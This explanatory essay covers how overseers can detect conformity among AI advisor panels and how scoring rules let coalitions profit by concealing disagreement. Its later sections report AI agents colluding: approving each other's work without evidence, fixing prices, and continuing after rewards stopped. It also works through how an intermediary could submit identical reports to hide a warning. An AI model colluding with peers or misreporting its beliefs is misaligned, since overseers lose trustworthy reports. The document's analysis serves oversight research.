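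So an overseer who wants to know whether an advisor was persuaded has to check the argument as well as the transcript. If the third advisor drops its objection because another advisor pointed to a test that covers the suspected bug, the company can run that test. If the other advisor said only that the release looked fine, the company has more reason to suspect that the third conformed, and if it did, its objection still deserves an answer. *Silent Dissent* (2026) suggests that an advisor that yields may still represent its original premise internally.

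The 29.3% probably includes some changes that happened by chance. Hao and colleagues ran each condition only once, and on another set of questions, GPT-4o gave different answers to identical requests 22% of the time. A copy that kept its answer in the solitary run might have changed it in a second one. The rate also varies widely between models. On the same benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers without any peers, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74%.

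Telling advisors to stand their ground helps them keep correct answers, but it also makes them ignore good advice. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. They told each model that four peers disagreed with its answer. When the peers were wrong, the models abandoned 22.8% of their correct answers on a broad test of knowledge, 54.8% on hard science questions and 71.0% on questions about obscure facts. With the most effective instruction from earlier research, models kept 7.9 percentage points more of their correct answers on the knowledge test, but they corrected 15.3 points fewer of their wrong answers when the peers were right.

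Only reasoning through the question before answering improved both figures. On subjects where the models could usually work out the answer themselves, it raised the first by 7.2 points and the second by 9.6. This makes sense because a model that can derive the answer has a way to judge its peers' claim, while one that can't can only choose between keeping its own answer and adopting theirs. On the hard science questions and obscure facts, reasoning had the same trade-off as the other methods.

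### When discussion improves the answer

Discussion can help individual advisors without helping the group. In Hao and colleagues' main experiment, copies that read their peers' reasoning were right on 45.9% of the disputed questions, against 42.2% after reconsidering alone. But across all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 77.35% of the time either way. Compared with reconsidering alone, discussion changed 107 majority votes from wrong to right and 107 from right to wrong, and it used 57% more tokens. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), debate beat voting only slightly on average, and many of its wins and losses cancelled out.

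One reason is that an advisor can only learn the right answer from a peer that has it. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, almost half of the copies that started wrong and stayed wrong after reconsidering alone had no peer with the right answer. Where at least one peer was right, discussion helped more than it hurt. After adjusting for how many peers backed a copy's first answer, wrong copies switched to the right answer 33% of the time after seeing their peers' answers, while right copies switched to a wrong one 24% of the time.

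Discussion helps more when the advisors know different things. If the company divides the logs, the code and the customer complaints among its advisors, a fault may be visible only to someone who combines all three, and a vote would miss it. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, tested nine models on puzzles of this kind. In each round, every agent publicly recommended an answer and could share one of its clues. The researchers also asked each agent the question separately and told it that nobody would see the reply.

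They then worked out when a correct minority can win over a wrong majority. Let c be how often an outvoted agent publicly gives the majority's answer, and a how often an agent that does so also gives that answer in private. Let γ be the net rate at which open dissent moves agents towards the right answer. If only a few agents are right, each round multiplies their number by about

1 − ca + (1 − c)γ.

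The term ca is the loss from right agents adopting the majority's answer, and (1 − c)γ is the gain from those that speak up. The minority grows if the gain exceeds the loss, which means that c must be below

c* = γ/(γ + a).

With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, for example, the threshold is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55, so a small correct minority dies out if outvoted agents go along with the majority more than 55% of the time. If they go along in public but never change their private answers, a is zero and the threshold rises to 1, so the right answer can survive even when they go along most of the time.

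In the experiments, teams gained less from discussion the further c rose above this threshold. The same held on two of three other benchmarks, and the third showed no clear pattern. Agents went along less often when told to answer honestly, and more often when told to value cohesion. When the researchers made the agents always state the majority's answer, the gain from discussion almost disappeared. Making them always state their own answer helped only one of four models, GPT-4o-mini, because the other three already gave the same answers in public and in private.

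The formula leaves out the exchange of evidence. It underestimated how often teams recovered from a wrong start, which happened when the hidden clues reached the group. Advisors sharing their evidence may therefore matter more to an overseer than advisors announcing their disagreement. Stronger models weren't always better at sharing evidence. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, mostly shared clues that supported their own choice, while the weaker GPT-4o-mini shared more of the decisive clues and gained more from discussion.

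Switching reasoning off also increased the gain from discussion, which seems to contradict Hussain and Nielbo's result. The results probably differ because Hussain and Nielbo's models could work out the answer from what they already knew, while most agents in these puzzles needed clues that only others had. Reasoning helps an advisor check a claim if the advisor has the information needed to check it. Otherwise, reasoning may just produce a better argument for the answer that the advisor or the majority already favours.

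Bertalanič and Fortuna also found two cases in which debate helped, each on 100 questions. A reasoning model with 8 billion parameters scored 90% on MMLU-Hard after debate and 87% after self-correction, though debate slightly lowered its maths score. A mixed team of Llama and Ministral copies scored 62% on the maths problems after debate and 50% after self-correction. On MMLU-Hard, debate lowered the team's score from 54.5% to 48%.

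### Larger and newer models

Most of these debate experiments used models with 7 to 10 billion parameters, or GPT-4o, and current models are far more capable. Size alone doesn't seem to stop a model from conforming to its peers. Among Hussain and Nielbo's 23 models, the more accurate ones conformed less on the multiple-choice tests, but the larger ones did not. When Bertalanič and Fortuna repeated their maths test with a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen, agreement after debate reached 96.5%, and debate still scored lower than self-correction (58.6% against 63.0%).

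*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six recent models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled in the missing word in sentences such as "Despite its plain appearance, the soup at the small roadside café was surprisingly ___." The researchers found each model's favourite word, then made the model choose between that word and an alternative. They repeated the choice after telling the model that up to ten other participants had all picked the alternative.

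All six models moved towards the invented consensus, but only when it was plausible. If the other word was one the model sometimes wrote itself, ten participants raised its share of the choices by an average of 49 percentage points, ranging from 33 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. If the model had never written the word but it had a similar meaning, the average shift was 30 points. If the meaning was very different, the models did not shift. Five participants were enough to produce most of the effect.

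This result suggests that frontier models are easiest to sway on questions where they are already undecided. The company would also most want to know that its advisors were divided on those questions. The result doesn't show that the models would talk each other out of correct answers, because the participants were scripted and choosing another word that fits is hardly an error.

Qian found that models changed their answers much less often in live discussions of 50 questions about politics and society. Each committee had two or three members. Some committees used only models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, and others mixed GPT-5.6 with open models. At the end, members still held the option they had started with in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. Some members will have agreed from the start and had no reason to change. The questions also had no correct answer, so no member could show that another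 had made a mistake.

The members' stated agreement was far less stable than their answers. When told to be friendly, they reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 71% to 96% of replies, compared with 10% to 19% when told to be hostile. An overseer who judged consensus by the tone of such a discussion would mostly be measuring the effect of the instructions. Comparing each advisor's chosen option before and after the discussion is more informative.

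## Why can paying each advisor for accuracy reward a false consensus?

Nobody rewarded the models in those discussions for agreeing, but an overseer who pays for accuracy may reward agreement by accident. Under the quadratic scoring rule, a lone forecaster maximizes its expected payment by reporting what it believes, but several forecasters can expect to earn more together if they hide their differences and pool their payments.

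### The gain from three reports of 60%

The three advisors privately put the chance that the release will fail at 40%, 50% and 90%. Under the quadratic rule, an advisor that reports p earns 1 − (1 − p)² if the release fails and 1 − p² if it works. Honest reports earn the three a total of 0.64 + 0.75 + 0.99 = 2.38 if it fails and 0.84 + 0.75 + 0.19 = 1.78 if it works. If all three report 60%, they earn 3 × 0.84 = 2.52 if it fails and 3 × 0.64 = 1.92 if it works. Their total rises by 0.14 in both cases, even though they know nothing more about the release.

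A *coalition* is a group that chooses its reports jointly and can share the reward. Economists call a coalition's misreport *arbitrage* if it never lowers the group's total reward and raises that total under at least one outcome.

The size of the gain follows from a little algebra. Let m be the average of the n advisors' beliefs pᵢ. If the release fails, moving every report to m raises the total payment by

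Σ(1 − pᵢ)² − n(1 − m)² = Σ(pᵢ − m)².

The two sides are equal because the sum of the squares of any n numbers is n times the square of their average, plus the sum of their squared distances from that average. If the release works, the gain is Σpᵢ² − nm², which is the same sum of squared distances. For the three advisors, it is 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.14.

The reward two advisors get for hiding a disagreement grows with the square of the gap between their beliefs. Chun and Shachter (2011), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, compare two advisors who believe 20% and 80% with two who believe 40% and 60%. Both pairs can gain by having each advisor report 50%, but the first pair gains nine times as much. The incentive to hide a disagreement is therefore strongest when the overseer would most want to see it.

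Under the same payments, a common report q pays the coalition more than honesty in both outcomes if 3(1 − q)² is below 0.62 and 3q² is below 1.22, which holds for q from 54.6% to 63.7%. Near the bottom of that range, the coalition gains almost nothing if the release fails and about 0.33 if it works. Other beliefs can also lead to the same report, since advisors who privately think 30%, 60% and 80% would profit from all reporting 60% too.

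The coalition can gain even while its members appear to disagree. If the original three report 50%, 60% and 70%, they gain 0.12 in either outcome. An overseer watching for suspiciously rare disagreement would see a healthy spread, and the advisor who believes 90% would seem only a little more worried than the others.

### Why every strictly proper rule has this problem

According to Freeman and colleagues, Simon French showed in 1985 that if a group's members disagree at all, the group gains under every *concave* scoring rule when they all report their average belief. The payment curve for each outcome bends downwards under such a rule, so the payment for the average report is higher than the average payment for their separate reports.

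Some strictly proper rules are not concave, and under these rules advisors who all report the average of their beliefs may not earn more than they would by reporting honestly. Under the spherical rule, for example, two advisors who believe 10% and 40% do not always earn more in total by both reporting 25%, but they do by both reporting 27.5%, whether or not the event happens. Chun and Shachter proved that, for every strictly proper rule on a yes-or-no event, a coalition whose members disagree has a shared report that always earns them more in total than honest reporting.

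Their proof can be drawn as a graph. Let G(p) be the expected payment of an honest forecaster who believes the release will fail with probability p. For the quadratic rule, G(p) = 1 − p + p². Under any strictly proper rule, G is strictly convex, meaning that it curves upwards. Reporting p amounts to choosing the tangent to the curve at p. The tangent's height at probability 1 is the payment if the release fails, and its height at 0 is the payment if it works. Its height at the advisor's actual belief is the payment the advisor expects.

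An advisor acting alone should report its true belief, because a line that touches the curve at any other point lies below the curve at that belief. The average of the lines that the coalition's members would choose honestly lies below the curve everywhere, because each line touches the curve at only one point and those points differ. Sliding this average line straight up until it touches the curve at some point q gives the line that an advisor gets for reporting q. The raised line is higher by the same amount at both ends, so if every member reports q, the coalition earns more whether the release fails or works.

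The slope of the curve at q has to equal the average of the slopes at the members' beliefs:

G′(q) = (1/n) ΣG′(pᵢ).

For the quadratic rule, G′(p) = 2p − 1, so q is the ordinary average. The line rises by about 0.047 for each of the three advisors, or 0.14 in total. Under the logarithmic rule, which pays the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, the same three would report about 64.5%.

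The convexity that makes a lone advisor report honestly also lets a coalition profit, so the overseer can't fix the problem by switching to another strictly proper rule that pays each advisor on its own report. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, extend the result to events with more than two outcomes for the common rules. They also show that reporting q gives the coalition the largest gain it can guarantee, even compared with strategies in which the members' reports differ.

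An overseer that expects collusion and wants only an average can therefore choose the scoring rule under which the coalition will report that average. Chun and Shachter likewise make an exception for an overseer that uses the quadratic rule and needs only the weighted average. But choosing the rule this way works only if the coalition wants a sure gain. A coalition run by someone who wants the highest *expected* payment would submit that person's own forecast for every member.

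### Paying advisors to beat one another

An overseer might try to remove the gain from colluding by making the advisors compete. Under one such rule, each advisor receives its own score minus the average score of the whole panel. An advisor acting alone still does best by reporting honestly, and because the payments always add up to zero, the whole panel can't increase its total payment by colluding.

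A coalition of only some of the advisors still gains under the competitive version of the rule. Chun and Shachter show that if c of n advisors collude, they keep a fraction 1 − c/n of what they would have gained under the ordinary rule, at the expense of the advisors outside the coalition. Suppose the advisors at 40% and 90% both report 65%. Under the quadratic rule, they would together gain 2 × 0.25² = 0.125. Under the competitive version, they keep a third of that, about 0.042, and the honest advisor at 50% loses the same amount. The overseer now sees two of the three advisors report that failure is more likely than not, though only one believes it.

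In a large panel of n advisors with similar spreads of opinion, the total gain from collusion is proportional to c(n − c), where c is the number who collude. This gain is highest when half the panel colludes, so competition may replace a false consensus across the whole panel with a false bloc within it. Competition also gives honest advisors less reason to take part.

Market scoring rules, which the economist Robin Hanson introduced, pay each forecaster for improving on the previous report. Chun and Shachter found arbitrage here too, but only if an outsider reports just before each coalition member and the outsiders don't react to what the coalition has said. Chun and Shachter call these conditions "rather strong". If the members report one right after another, their intermediate scores cancel, and only the last report affects the coalition's total.

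*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes competition for a different purpose. Its zero-sum contest for accuracy between AI predictors removes their incentive to influence the decision that their forecasts inform. With two predictors, the only possible coalition is the whole panel, whose total score is fixed. With three or more, Chun and Shachter's result suggests that two of them could still coordinate to raise their combined score and lower that of the rest, at least if the contest compares each score with the panel's average.

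Chun and Shachter doubted that any strictly proper payment rule could rule out arbitrage, though Neyman and Roughgarden later found some that do.

### What a coalition needs

Freeman and colleagues explicitly assume that the forecasters know each other, can tell each other what they believe, can transfer money among themselves, and have to keep their promises.

Sharing the payments matters because none of the three advisors would report 60% for its own payment alone. Based on its own belief, the advisor at 90% expects to lose 0.3² = 0.09 by reporting 60%, and the advisors at 40% and 50% expect to lose 0.04 and 0.01. They can all expect a loss even though the group is certain to gain, because they disagree about how likely each outcome is.

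Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, shows how to divide the money so that every member is better off. Each receives what its honest report would have earned, plus an equal share of the gain.

| Private belief | Honest pay (fails / works) | Pay for reporting 60% | Pay after sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.64 / 0.84 | 0.84 / 0.64 | 0.687 / 0.887 |
| 50% | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.84 / 0.64 | 0.797 / 0.797 |
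| 90% | 0.99 / 0.19 | 0.84 / 0.64 | 1.037 / 0.237 |
| Total | 2.38 / 1.78 | 2.52 / 1.92 | 2.52 / 1.92 |

If the release works, the advisor at 90% has to hand over about 0.40 of its 0.64 payment. An advisor that could keep its own payment would do better to agree to the plan and quietly report its real belief.

The members must also be honest with each other, since how they divide the gain depends on what each one claims to believe. According to Chun and Shachter, they would be honest if the quadratic rule applies, the members report their average and share the gain in proportion to their weights, and each expects the others' average belief to match its own. The coalition then learns the private judgments that the overseer was paying for.

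### Which groups of AI advisors fit

These theorems are about forecasters who want money, and they were developed mostly with people in mind. Applying them to AI advisors is an inference, and whether it holds depends on who can see the forecasts and who collects the reward.

Suppose a developer trains three advisors together and gives each of them the panel's total score. This **team reward** is already shared, so the advisors need no side payments. An advisor that can't see the other forecasts can raise the total only by raising its own score, so the team reward alone doesn't produce a false consensus. The risk comes from also letting the advisors exchange forecasts before they report, as in multi-agent debate. Freeman and colleagues raise the same worry about human forecasters who deliberate in small groups before reporting.

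The theorems also treat beliefs as fixed. If discussion reasonably moves the advisor at 90% down to 60%, that advisor will expect a higher payment from reporting 60%, even if it keeps only its own payment. The spread then disappears without a coalition.

**Copies of a model trained together** may not be a coalition, even if they look like one. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) had an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, write eight forecasts for each question. They scored each forecast separately with a strictly proper rule, then trained the model to favour forecasts that beat the group's average. This has the same form as the competitive payment rule. But the model wrote each forecast without seeing the other seven, and each forecast was credited only for its own score, so the eight copies could not coordinate on a question. Copies that read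 one another's drafts and received the group's average score would be much closer to a coalition.

The same experiment shows that an incentive alone doesn't determine what a model learns. In theory, all five rules that Turtel and colleagues tested reward honesty equally. But after training, the average gap between the forecast probabilities and how often the events happened was 4.3 percentage points with the logarithmic rule and 9.5 with a rule that puts most weight on forecasts near 50%. Advisors might never find a misreport that would raise their reward, or they might learn to make one without planning to.

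*PROVE* (2026) provides some evidence of such drift in a different task, where language-model agents checked each other's work and learned from feedback on the outcome. Colluding earned them the most reward, and they learned to do it during the task. When their rejections were contradicted, they concluded that they should relax the rule they were enforcing. A training method that rewarded verified evidence cut the collusion rate from 65.0% to 1.0%, with no detectable change in task success. Because these agents were approving work rather than pooling forecasts, the result supports the general worry about joint rewards more than the mathematical argument about arbitrage.

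The theorems apply poorly to models from competing developers if the overseer queries them separately and their rewards are never pooled. These models may share errors, but none can compensate another for a misreport. An advisor that cares about something other than its score, such as getting the release approved, might misreport under any payment rule.

The closest fit may be an intermediary that queries several models on the overseer's behalf. Chun and Shachter describe a web portal that collects people's forecasts, submits an identical report for each person, and pays each what their own forecast would have earned. The portal keeps the rest of the money, needs no knowledge of the subject, and can do this without the forecasters finding out. An AI agent that consults three models and is rewarded for the accuracy of each answer it returns would be in the same position. It would see every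 forecast, write every report and collect every reward, so it would need neither trust nor side payments. Even if the three models honestly answered 40%, 50% and 90%, the company would see three reports of 60%.

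## Can a payment rule take away the gain from hiding disagreement?

The intermediary in that example profits because the overseer pays for each forecast separately. An overseer can instead use a *contract function*, a payment rule in which each advisor's reward may depend on everyone's reports as well as on the outcome. The competitive rule is one such rule, but it prevents only the coalition of the whole panel from profiting. It is harder to find a rule that stops coalitions of every size from profiting and still gives each advisor a strict incentive to be honest.

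### A rule for forecasts that avoid the extremes

Freeman and colleagues found a rule that works if every report stays a fixed distance ε away from 0 and 1. Let S be the sum of the n reports, let x be 1 if the release fails and 0 if it works, and let k be an even number. Advisor i receives

Mᵢ = (S − n/2)ᵏ + k(x − pᵢ)(S − n/2)ᵏ⁻¹.

An advisor controls only its own report, so from its point of view the first term is a curve that bends upwards, and the full payment is a tangent to that curve. An advisor acting alone therefore does best by reporting its belief, as it does under an ordinary strictly proper rule.

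The new property is that a coalition's total payment depends only on the sum of its members' reports. If k is greater than (n + 2)/2ε, raising that sum increases the total payment if the release fails and reduces it if the release works. Lowering the sum does the opposite. Any change to the sum therefore reduces the total payment under one of the outcomes, and misreports that keep the sum the same don't change the payment.

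The drawback is the size of the payments. For five advisors and reports between 10% and 90%, k must be above 35, and Freeman and colleagues estimate the largest payments at around 10¹³. Their estimate allows all five advisors to report 100%, which is above the 90% limit, but if all five reported 90%, each would still owe about 10¹² if the release worked.

The overseer can divide all the payments by a large constant, but then most forecasts earn almost nothing. Suppose the company allows reports between 5% and 95% and sets k at 52. If its three advisors all reported 95% and the release worked, each would owe about 200 million units. If they reported 40%, 50% and 90%, none would gain or lose more than about 10⁻²⁵ of a unit. The incentive to be honest would still exist in theory, but it would be too small to affect any training process.

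The payments are also a poor guide to who was right. Whenever the reports average more than 50%, an advisor who gives a lower report earns more than one who gives a higher report, whatever happens. The advisor who reported 40% would be paid more than the advisor who reported 90% even if the release failed. An overseer using this rule would have to keep a separate record of accuracy.

### Asking for less than an exact probability

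Freeman and colleagues also studied rules that never punish honesty but don't always reward it. The simplest pays one unit to every advisor whose report was on the right side of 50%. A coalition can't profit from this rule, because moving a member across the line gains a unit under one outcome and loses a unit under the other. They proved that when the same proper scoring rule pays each advisor for its own report, the only rules without arbitrage are flat fees and rules with a single dividing line like this one. Once there are three levels of payment, some groups of high and low forecasters can gain by all moving to the middle.

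A single line preserves some disagreement. With reports of 40%, 50% and 90%, two advisors are on the "fail" side (a report of exactly 50% counts as "fail") and one is on the "work" side. If all three reported 60%, they would earn one unit more if the release failed and one unit less if it worked. The coalition therefore can't turn a split vote into a unanimous one without taking a risk. But it can move reports within either side of the line without losing any payment, so the overseer learns nothing reliable about how strongly anyone leans.

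Another option is to pay everyone the score of the *median* report. Changing the median always lowers the payment under one outcome, so this rule has no arbitrage either. But all the advisors earn the same amount however accurate each one was, and an advisor has a reason to be honest only if its report might affect the median. Our three advisors could all report 50%, their actual median, and lose nothing.

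Freeman and colleagues add a small fraction of the median payment to the threshold payment. The fraction has to be small because advisors could gain by hiding their disagreement if both payments had full weight. In that case, three advisors who reported their true estimates of 100%, 100% and 0% would earn a total of 5 if the event happened and 1 if it didn't. If they all reported 50% instead, they would earn 5.25 if it happened and 2.25 if it didn't.

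They consider rules of this kind a practical choice for an overseer worried about collusion. But the combined rule still lets advisors hide a good deal of disagreement from an overseer who wants to see it. Reports of 49%, 50% and 50% earn the same total as reports of 40%, 50% and 90%, because both sets have the same median and the same number of advisors on each side of the line.

### The rule that rules out arbitrage

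Neyman and Roughgarden found a strictly proper rule that has no arbitrage for any coalition and needs no limits on the reports. Let s be the quadratic score in their version, which is 1 − 2(1 − p)² for a forecast that put probability p on what happened. Let p̄₋ᵢ be the average probability that the *other* advisors put on what happened. Advisor i receives

Πᵢ = s(pᵢ) − (n − 1)² s(p̄₋ᵢ) + αp̄₋ᵢ.

The number α is fixed in advance. For a yes-or-no event, it must be either negative or at least 4(n − 1)². (With more possible outcomes, the upper threshold is higher.)

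An advisor can't affect the last two terms, so it maximizes its expected payment by maximizing its own quadratic score, which it does by reporting honestly. Neyman explains in his thesis that the multiplier (n − 1)² makes a coalition's total payment depend only on its average report, and the α term ensures that changing that average lowers the total under at least one outcome.

The proof for two outcomes needs only school algebra. Suppose the release fails. Let S be the sum of all the reports, T the sum of the reports from a coalition of c advisors, and R the sum of the reports from the other advisors.

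The advisor's own score contributes −2(1 − pᵢ)², apart from a constant. The other advisors' reports add up to S − pᵢ, so the second term contributes 2(n − 1 − S + pᵢ)². Completing the square absorbs the α term and gives

Πᵢ = 2(d − S + pᵢ)² − 2(1 − pᵢ)² + constant, where d = n − 1 − α/[4(n − 1)].

This is a difference of two squares, so it factorizes:

Πᵢ = 2(d + 1 − S)(d − 1 − S + 2pᵢ) + constant.

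The first bracket is the same for every advisor. Adding up the payments of the c coalition members therefore gives

2(d + 1 − S)[c(d − 1 − S) + 2T] + constant.

With the outsiders' reports fixed, S is just T + R, and the individual reports have dropped out. The coalition can affect its total only through T. The slope of the total with respect to T is

4[(c − 2)T − (c − 1)(d − R) + 1].

If α is negative, d is greater than n − 1. T is at most c and R is at most n − c, so the square bracket is less than c(c − 2) − (c − 1)² + 1, which is 0, and the total falls as T rises. If α is at least 4(n − 1)², d is at most 0 and the bracket is at least 1, so the total rises with T.

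The formula treats the two outcomes alike, so the same argument applies if the release works, with 1 − p in place of p. Raising T lowers the coalition's probabilities of success, so it has the opposite effect on the coalition's total payment under that outcome. Whether the coalition raises or lowers T, it loses under one of the outcomes, which rules out arbitrage.

Apart from scale and a constant, Freeman and colleagues' rule with k = 2 is the member of the same family with α = 2n(n − 1). For three or more advisors, this value lies between 0 and 4(n − 1)², the range where the proof fails. In an example from Freeman and colleagues, five advisors report 0%, 0%, 0%, 98% and 98%, and the last two would both earn more under either outcome if they both reported 97%. Freeman and colleagues prevented this by raising k, which makes the payments extremely large, while Neyman and Roughgarden chose α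 outside the range. For three advisors and α = −1, every payment lies between −6 and 5, and adding a flat fee can make them all positive without changing any incentive.

### Hiding the disagreement costs nothing

Here is what the three advisors would earn with α = −1.

| Report | If the release fails | If it works |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −3.70 | 0.30 |
| 50% | −3.17 | −0.47 |
| 90% | −1.05 | −3.55 |
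| **Total for 40%, 50%, 90%** | −7.92 | −3.72 |
| **Total for 60%, 60%, 60%** | −7.92 | −3.72 |

For a general α, both sets of reports earn −6.12 + 1.8α if the release fails and −2.52 + 1.2α if it works. The advisors no longer earn more by hiding their differences, but they don't earn less either. They can also invent a disagreement without losing money, since three advisors who all believe 60% could report 20%, 60% and 100%.

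So the theorem solves the economists' problem by removing the profit from hiding disagreement, but it only partly solves the overseer's. If the members of a coalition share their pay and won't risk a loss, they have to report their true average, but they can still hide how much they differ. The payments don't deter them if they have even a slight reason of another kind to look unanimous. They might want the release approved, or have learned that overseers ask fewer questions of a panel that agrees.

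Even a cleverer formula cannot penalize all concealment, at least if small changes in the reports make only small changes in the payments. Two advisors choose two numbers, but their total payment if the release fails is a single number. A continuous function of two numbers always takes the same value at two different points, so at least two different pairs of reports must earn the same total if the release fails. If those pairs earned different totals when the release works, switching from the lower-paying pair to the higher-paying one would be arbitrage. An arbitrage-free rule must therefore pay both pairs the same total under either outcome, so a coalition can swap one for the other without losing money. An overseer has some choice over which misreports go unpenalized, as the threshold rule illustrates.

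The choice of α affects which advisors earn more. With a negative α, an advisor that put more probability on what happened always earns more than one that put less, as in the table. With α = 16, the lowest positive value allowed for three advisors, this order can reverse. If the release failed, the advisor at 90% would earn 6.60 and the advisor at 40% would earn 8.20.

### Collusion that pays on average

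A joint misreport counts as arbitrage only if the coalition can never lose by it, but real colluders may accept some risk of loss if they expect to gain. Neyman and Roughgarden's own rule permits what they call *expected arbitrage*, a joint misreport that no coalition member expects, given their own beliefs, to lower the group's total payment and that at least one member expects to raise it.

In Neyman's example, all the advisors believe that the two outcomes are equally likely. With three advisors, each expects to earn 1.5 more if they all report certainty, whichever outcome they pick and whatever α is. If α is negative but close to zero, three advisors who are *certain* that the release will fail would each expect to earn about 6 more by all declaring it certain to work.

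The same thing happens with the company's panel. Suppose α is again −1 and the advisors at 40%, 50% and 90% all report a 10% chance of failure. Their total rises by 13.2 if the release fails and falls by 7.8 if it works. The advisor at 40% therefore expects the total to rise by 0.6, the one at 50% expects 2.7, and the one at 90% expects 11.1. All three would agree to the plan, and the company would see a confident panel recommending the release, even though the advisors' actual beliefs average a 60% chance of failure.

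This happens because the large penalty for other advisors' accuracy makes each advisor better off when the rest are wrong. With a negative α, the group as a whole therefore earns more by being wrong together. With a large positive α, the group instead gains by exaggerating. At α = 16, the same three advisors would all expect to gain by reporting that failure is certain. That is probably the safer kind of mistake for a software release, but it hides the disagreement just as thoroughly, and the payments can no longer be used to identify the most accurate advisor.

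As with arbitrage, an advisor that keeps its own pay has an incentive to break the agreement. In the example with beliefs of 50%, an advisor that does so by reporting 50% expects to earn 0.5 more.

Under the ordinary quadratic rule, a team reward doesn't produce a false consensus on its own. But under Neyman and Roughgarden's arbitrage-free rule, each advisor's report also affects what the others are paid. Suppose three advisors each believe an event has a 50% chance, and α is −1. If one reports 100% while the others stay at 50%, their expected total payment rises by 0.5, without any communication or agreement. The arbitrage-free rule is therefore a bad choice for a developer who trains several advisors on their combined payment. It is also a bad choice where an intermediary collects everyone's pay, unless the intermediary refuses all risk.

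Neyman's thesis also defines *redistributional arbitrage*, in which the members agree on how to divide the money so that none expects to be worse off and at least one expects to be better off. He proves that expected arbitrage always makes this possible. The equal split from the original example works here too if losses are also shared equally. In the plan to report 10%, each advisor would receive 4.4 more than its honest pay if the release failed and 2.6 less if it worked. Even the advisor at 40% expects to gain 0.2.

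Neyman left open whether any strictly proper rule avoids redistributional arbitrage. Under a literal reading of his definition, none does, but this has little to do with the payment rule, because advisors who disagree can always bet against each other. Suppose one advisor puts the chance that a release fails at 90% and another puts it at 40%. If the first wins 0.35 from the second when the release fails and pays it 0.65 when the release works, each expects to gain 0.25. They can make that bet while reporting honestly, so it gives them no reason to hide anything. A more useful question is whether misreporting lets them gain more than they could from the bet alone.

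### Does random pairing solve it?

Neyman and Roughgarden also left open whether any strictly proper rule avoids expected arbitrage. Edwards (2024), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage*, says that two do. In the first, the overseer collects all the reports, then divides the advisors into random pairs and pays each one its quadratic score minus its partner's. Edwards reasons that advisors can't coordinate in advance if they don't know who their partner will be.

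The payment rule works for a panel of two because their payments always cancel, so they can never raise their total. Edwards proves that no matched pair can gain and concludes that no coalition can. But in a larger panel, coalition members will often be matched with outsiders, and the proof doesn't cover those cases.

Suppose three of four advisors form a coalition, with beliefs of 40%, 50% and 90%. One of them will face the outsider, and the other two will face each other, so their payments cancel out. The coalition therefore earns the score of whichever member draws the outsider, minus the outsider's score. Honest reports earned the three a total of 2.38 or 1.78 in the original example, so on the same scale that member's score averages 0.793 if the release fails and 0.593 if it works. If all three report 60% instead, the score is 0.84 or 0.64, whoever draws the outsider. The coalition gains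 an average of 0.047 under either outcome, so every member expects the total to rise whatever it believes about the release.

In general, a coalition of c advisors out of n receives, averaged over the possible pairings,

(n − c)/(n − 1) × (the sum of its members' scores) − (an amount it can't affect).

The multiplier is zero only for the whole panel, so any smaller coalition whose members disagree can still gain by reporting their average. Random pairing pays each advisor, on average, exactly n/(n − 1) times what the competitive rule would pay. Chun and Shachter's earlier proof that partial coalitions profit under the competitive rule therefore applies to random pairing too.

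The random draw adds some risk. If the advisor at 90% happens to face the outsider and the release fails, the coalition would have done better with honest reports. Over many questions, though, the luck averages out and the coalition still gains.

Edwards's second rule arranges the advisors in a random ring and pays each its own score minus the score of the advisor before it. The average payments are the same as with random pairs, so the same coalitions profit. Edwards's proof assumes that a coalition's members sit next to each other in the ring, but the random order can separate them.

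The assumption does hold if there are exactly three advisors, because any two of them are neighbours, so the overseer can announce a fixed order instead of a random one. When two neighbours collude, the first one's score cancels, and their total is the second one's score minus the outsider's. The second expects that total to fall if it misreports, so it won't agree to misreport. If all three collude, their total is always zero. A fixed ring of three is therefore strictly proper and has no expected arbitrage.

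With four advisors in a fixed ring, the first and third are not neighbours, so neither one's score cancels. If they believe 40% and 90%, together they gain 0.125 by both reporting 65%. Neyman and Roughgarden's question still appears to be open for panels of four or more.

The company has three advisors, so it could use the ring. The ring would remove the incentive to report 10% together, but it would make concealment even easier. Since the whole panel earns zero whatever it reports, the three could agree on any number without losing pay, and the overseer could no longer count on getting even their average. If two neighbours colluded, the first could likewise report anything without reducing their combined pay. If the first is the advisor at 90%, the pair could hide its warning this way.

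### Advisors that learn from their payments

These results all concern advisors that work out which joint report pays best, but AI advisors may learn to collude without working this out. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of six decades of research on incentives, describes language models that set prices above the competitive level although nobody told them to collude. The models don't communicate, and the collusion comes from the learning process itself. The survey concludes that the classical definitions of a coalition-proof rule don't capture this. Proving that no coalition can profit is still useful because it rules out one thing that training could reinforce, but it doesn't guarantee that the models will learn to be honest.

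Penalizing collusion is also difficult, because the penalty may have to be very large. In *PROVE*'s experiments, agents that colluded by accepting each other's work without evidence succeeded at the task 87% of the time, and changing the best strategy required a penalty weight of about 11. The required weight grows without limit as agents improve, presumably because unchecked work from a competent partner is rarely wrong. With very large penalties, a few rare failures dominate the training signal. Freeman and colleagues' rule has a similar problem, in that its incentives are correct in theory but too uneven to learn from.

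Changing the payments later may not undo what the agents have already learned. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) reports that language-model agents kept colluding after researchers told them that rewards would no longer be paid. In another test, collusion persisted after one partner was replaced and the researchers told the remaining agent that its new partner had no memory of earlier rounds. An overseer that switches to an arbitrage-free rule may therefore need to retrain its advisors or start with new ones.

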